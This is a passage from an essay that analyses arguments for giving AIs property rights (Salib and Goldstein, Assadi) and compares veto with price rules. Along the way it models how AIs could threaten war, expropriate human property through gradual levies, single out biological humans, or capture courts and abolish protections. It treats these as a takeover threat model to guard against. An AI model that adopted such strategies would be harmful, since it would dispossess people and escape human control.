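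Trust also matters, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. That threshold falls to about 17% if trade is worth 10,000 and rises to about 99.9% if it is worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights while AIs are still weak, to show that humans intend to trade.

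There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, neither group could replace the other with cheaper copies of itself.

The argument depends on humans having something to sell after AIs have bought whatever resources they want. Human labour could remain valuable even if AIs did every job better. An AI short of specialised chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans do not need those chips to live. Energy, the resource in the example of the 120 digital minds, is different because humans cannot live without it. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy might do better by seizing the power supply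 and letting humans starve.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. Non-citizens and foreign companies often have enforceable contracts without a vote, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that the contracts become worthless. AIs might therefore gain enough from the legal system to support it without controlling the official price of human homes. Salib and Goldstein are less willing to let AIs freely copy or improve themselves, because doing either could make AIs strong enough to stop needing humans.

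### AIs with property to lose

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with their own property would have a reason to respect human owners even when humans have no useful work to do. The AIs would fear that taking property from humans could make their own less secure. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

He compares humans to Alaskans, who own roughly $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win if it came to a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing, which in Michelman's terms would be an enormous demoralization cost.

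Assadi's historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and requisitioned grain. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The seizures probably did not cause all of this decline, because a civil war was going on at the same time. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people running the farms and factories, whereas humans in his scenario would be living off their investments.

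Filan questions the second point, suggesting that AIs could agree to take property only from owners who do nothing useful, which would leave productive AIs with little to fear. Assadi replies that an AI that is productive now may later be replaced by better models. If it expects that, it would want the law to protect owners who no longer work. Even if the most advanced AIs never became obsolete, weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages after seeing what had happened to humans.

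An AI might own $1 million and stand to receive $50,000 if AIs divided up all human property. It should refuse to take part if the precedent would raise its risk of losing everything by more than five percentage points. Assadi's argument works if most AIs think the precedent would raise their risk by at least that much.

It does not work if a single AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to do without the others. Assadi puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%. It also does not work if AIs can coordinate perfectly, which he doubts, because they would still have reasons to hide information from one another and would find it hard to guarantee their future behaviour. Even an AI that several parties built jointly to enforce a treaty might contain a flaw that one of them had planted.

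The two arguments for giving AIs property rights therefore depend on different conditions:

| | Humans still have something to sell | Humans have nothing to sell |
|---|---|---|
| AIs compete and distrust one another | Both arguments apply | Only Assadi's applies |
| AIs act as one | Only Salib and Goldstein's applies | Neither applies |

### Taking a little at a time

Both arguments are much better at explaining why AIs would not take everything than why they would not take something.

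Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to end up with 40%, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If AIs would instead win 95% of the time, they could expect 76% from a war, and humans 4%. Both sides would then prefer peace as long as humans kept between 4% and 24%. If humans owned 60% of all resources, AIs could credibly threaten war unless humans handed over at least 36% of the total. The prospect of future trade would make AIs less willing to fight and let humans keep more, but the model gives no reason to expect them to keep all of it.

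Assadi's argument has a similar gap. If AIs took 2% of human property, the AI with $1 million would gain $1,000, and a 2% levy on its own property would cost it $20,000. It should still refuse if the precedent raised its risk of such a levy by more than five percentage points. But the damage to the rest of the economy would be far smaller, because few owners would abandon a business over a 2% levy. If the levy came every year and humans spent all their income, they would lose half their property in 35 years and 87% in a century.

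Assadi observes that conquerors seldom take everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. This makes total expropriation seem less likely, but families could still lose most of their land.

### Taking only from humans

To single out humans, AIs would need a dividing line that each trusted the others not to move, but they would not need perfect coordination. "Biological humans" would be a much better line than "owners who are no longer useful", because any AI might stop being useful but none will ever become a biological human.

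Assadi replies that companies and communities might mix humans and AIs so thoroughly that few alliances would follow that line. He adds that people who draw such lines sometimes move them, and cites the Lutheran pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The example only partly supports Assadi's reply. Niemöller objected only when the persecution reached people close to him, and AIs that reasoned as he did might defend human owners too late.

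The United States is a harder case for Assadi. During allotment, Native Americans lost most of their land, while settlers kept buying, mortgaging and farming theirs. Assadi argues that the earlier removal of the Cherokee harmed Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them got worse. But that harm arose in dealings with other tribes, and settlers apparently did not conclude that the government would take their own farms next.

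Assadi finds Tasmania the most difficult case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its people had lost most of their technology by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and removed the survivors, and he accepts that taking everything was plausibly in the colonists' interest. He adds that there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with.

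That last claim is doubtful. A colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, did negotiate with Tasmanian groups in the early 1830s before they moved to Flinders Island. In 1846, survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with the colonial government and kept their side of it. They had been able to bargain, but no court would enforce the agreement against the colony.

The case meets the stated conditions under which both arguments fail. The colonists wanted land far more than Tasmanian labour, so they had little future trade to lose. The Tasmanians had no place in the colonists' property system, so dispossessing them did not make any colonist's title less secure. Assadi concludes that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. If AIs joined the economy gradually, he expects something closer to the relationship between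 Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach, in which Amazon is vastly better organised but leaves the seller's cart alone.

A veto for human owners only would draw the line between humans and AIs that makes human property easiest to single out, which is a reason to give digital minds the same veto.

### A veto or a price

A veto is easier to monitor than a price. If somebody takes the family's land without consent, the neighbours can see it, and so can any AI worried about its own property. But if an assessor lowers the official price from $400,000 to $392,000, the cut looks like an ordinary disagreement about the property market. Another 2% cut the next year looks much the same, and there is no obvious point at which the family's allies should decide the price has become a pretence.

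Regulation can lower the price even less visibly. Miceli and Segerson note that American governments nearly always pay when they physically take land, but generally do not have to pay when they restrict its use. A council could ban housing on the two acres, which might cut their market value from $400,000 to $50,000, and then take the land. A constitutional guarantee of 150% of market value would bring the family only $75,000. A veto would let the family refuse that price, but the council could keep the ban, and an annual tax could still force the family out.

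On the other hand, rich digital minds have much more to gain by abolishing a veto than by lowering a price. The thousand parcels of Guidacres are worth $8 million to their human owners and $1 billion to the digital buyers. If the buyers can already take the parcels for $8,000 each, corrupting the assessor can save them at most $8 million. If they need every owner's consent and split the surplus equally with the owners, they pay $504 million, so replacing the veto with the official price would save them $496 million. If a holdout blocks the sale, they would gain $992 million by abolishing the veto.

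A low official price may therefore last longer than a veto, but mainly because it leaves the humans little worth taking. A higher price would give the digital minds less reason to abolish the rule than a veto would, while still leaving the owners part of the gain. At $100,000 a parcel, the owners would receive $100 million for land worth $8 million to them, and the digital minds would keep $900 million. But a generous price would also need protection, since cutting it to $8,000 would save the digital minds $92 million.

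The choice between a property rule and a liability rule depends partly on who enforces it. If courts are independent and many owners, human and digital, would see a single forced sale as a threat to themselves, a breach of one owner's veto gives them a clear signal to act. But digital minds that choose the judges and don't need human cooperation could abolish the veto or lower the price set under a liability rule.
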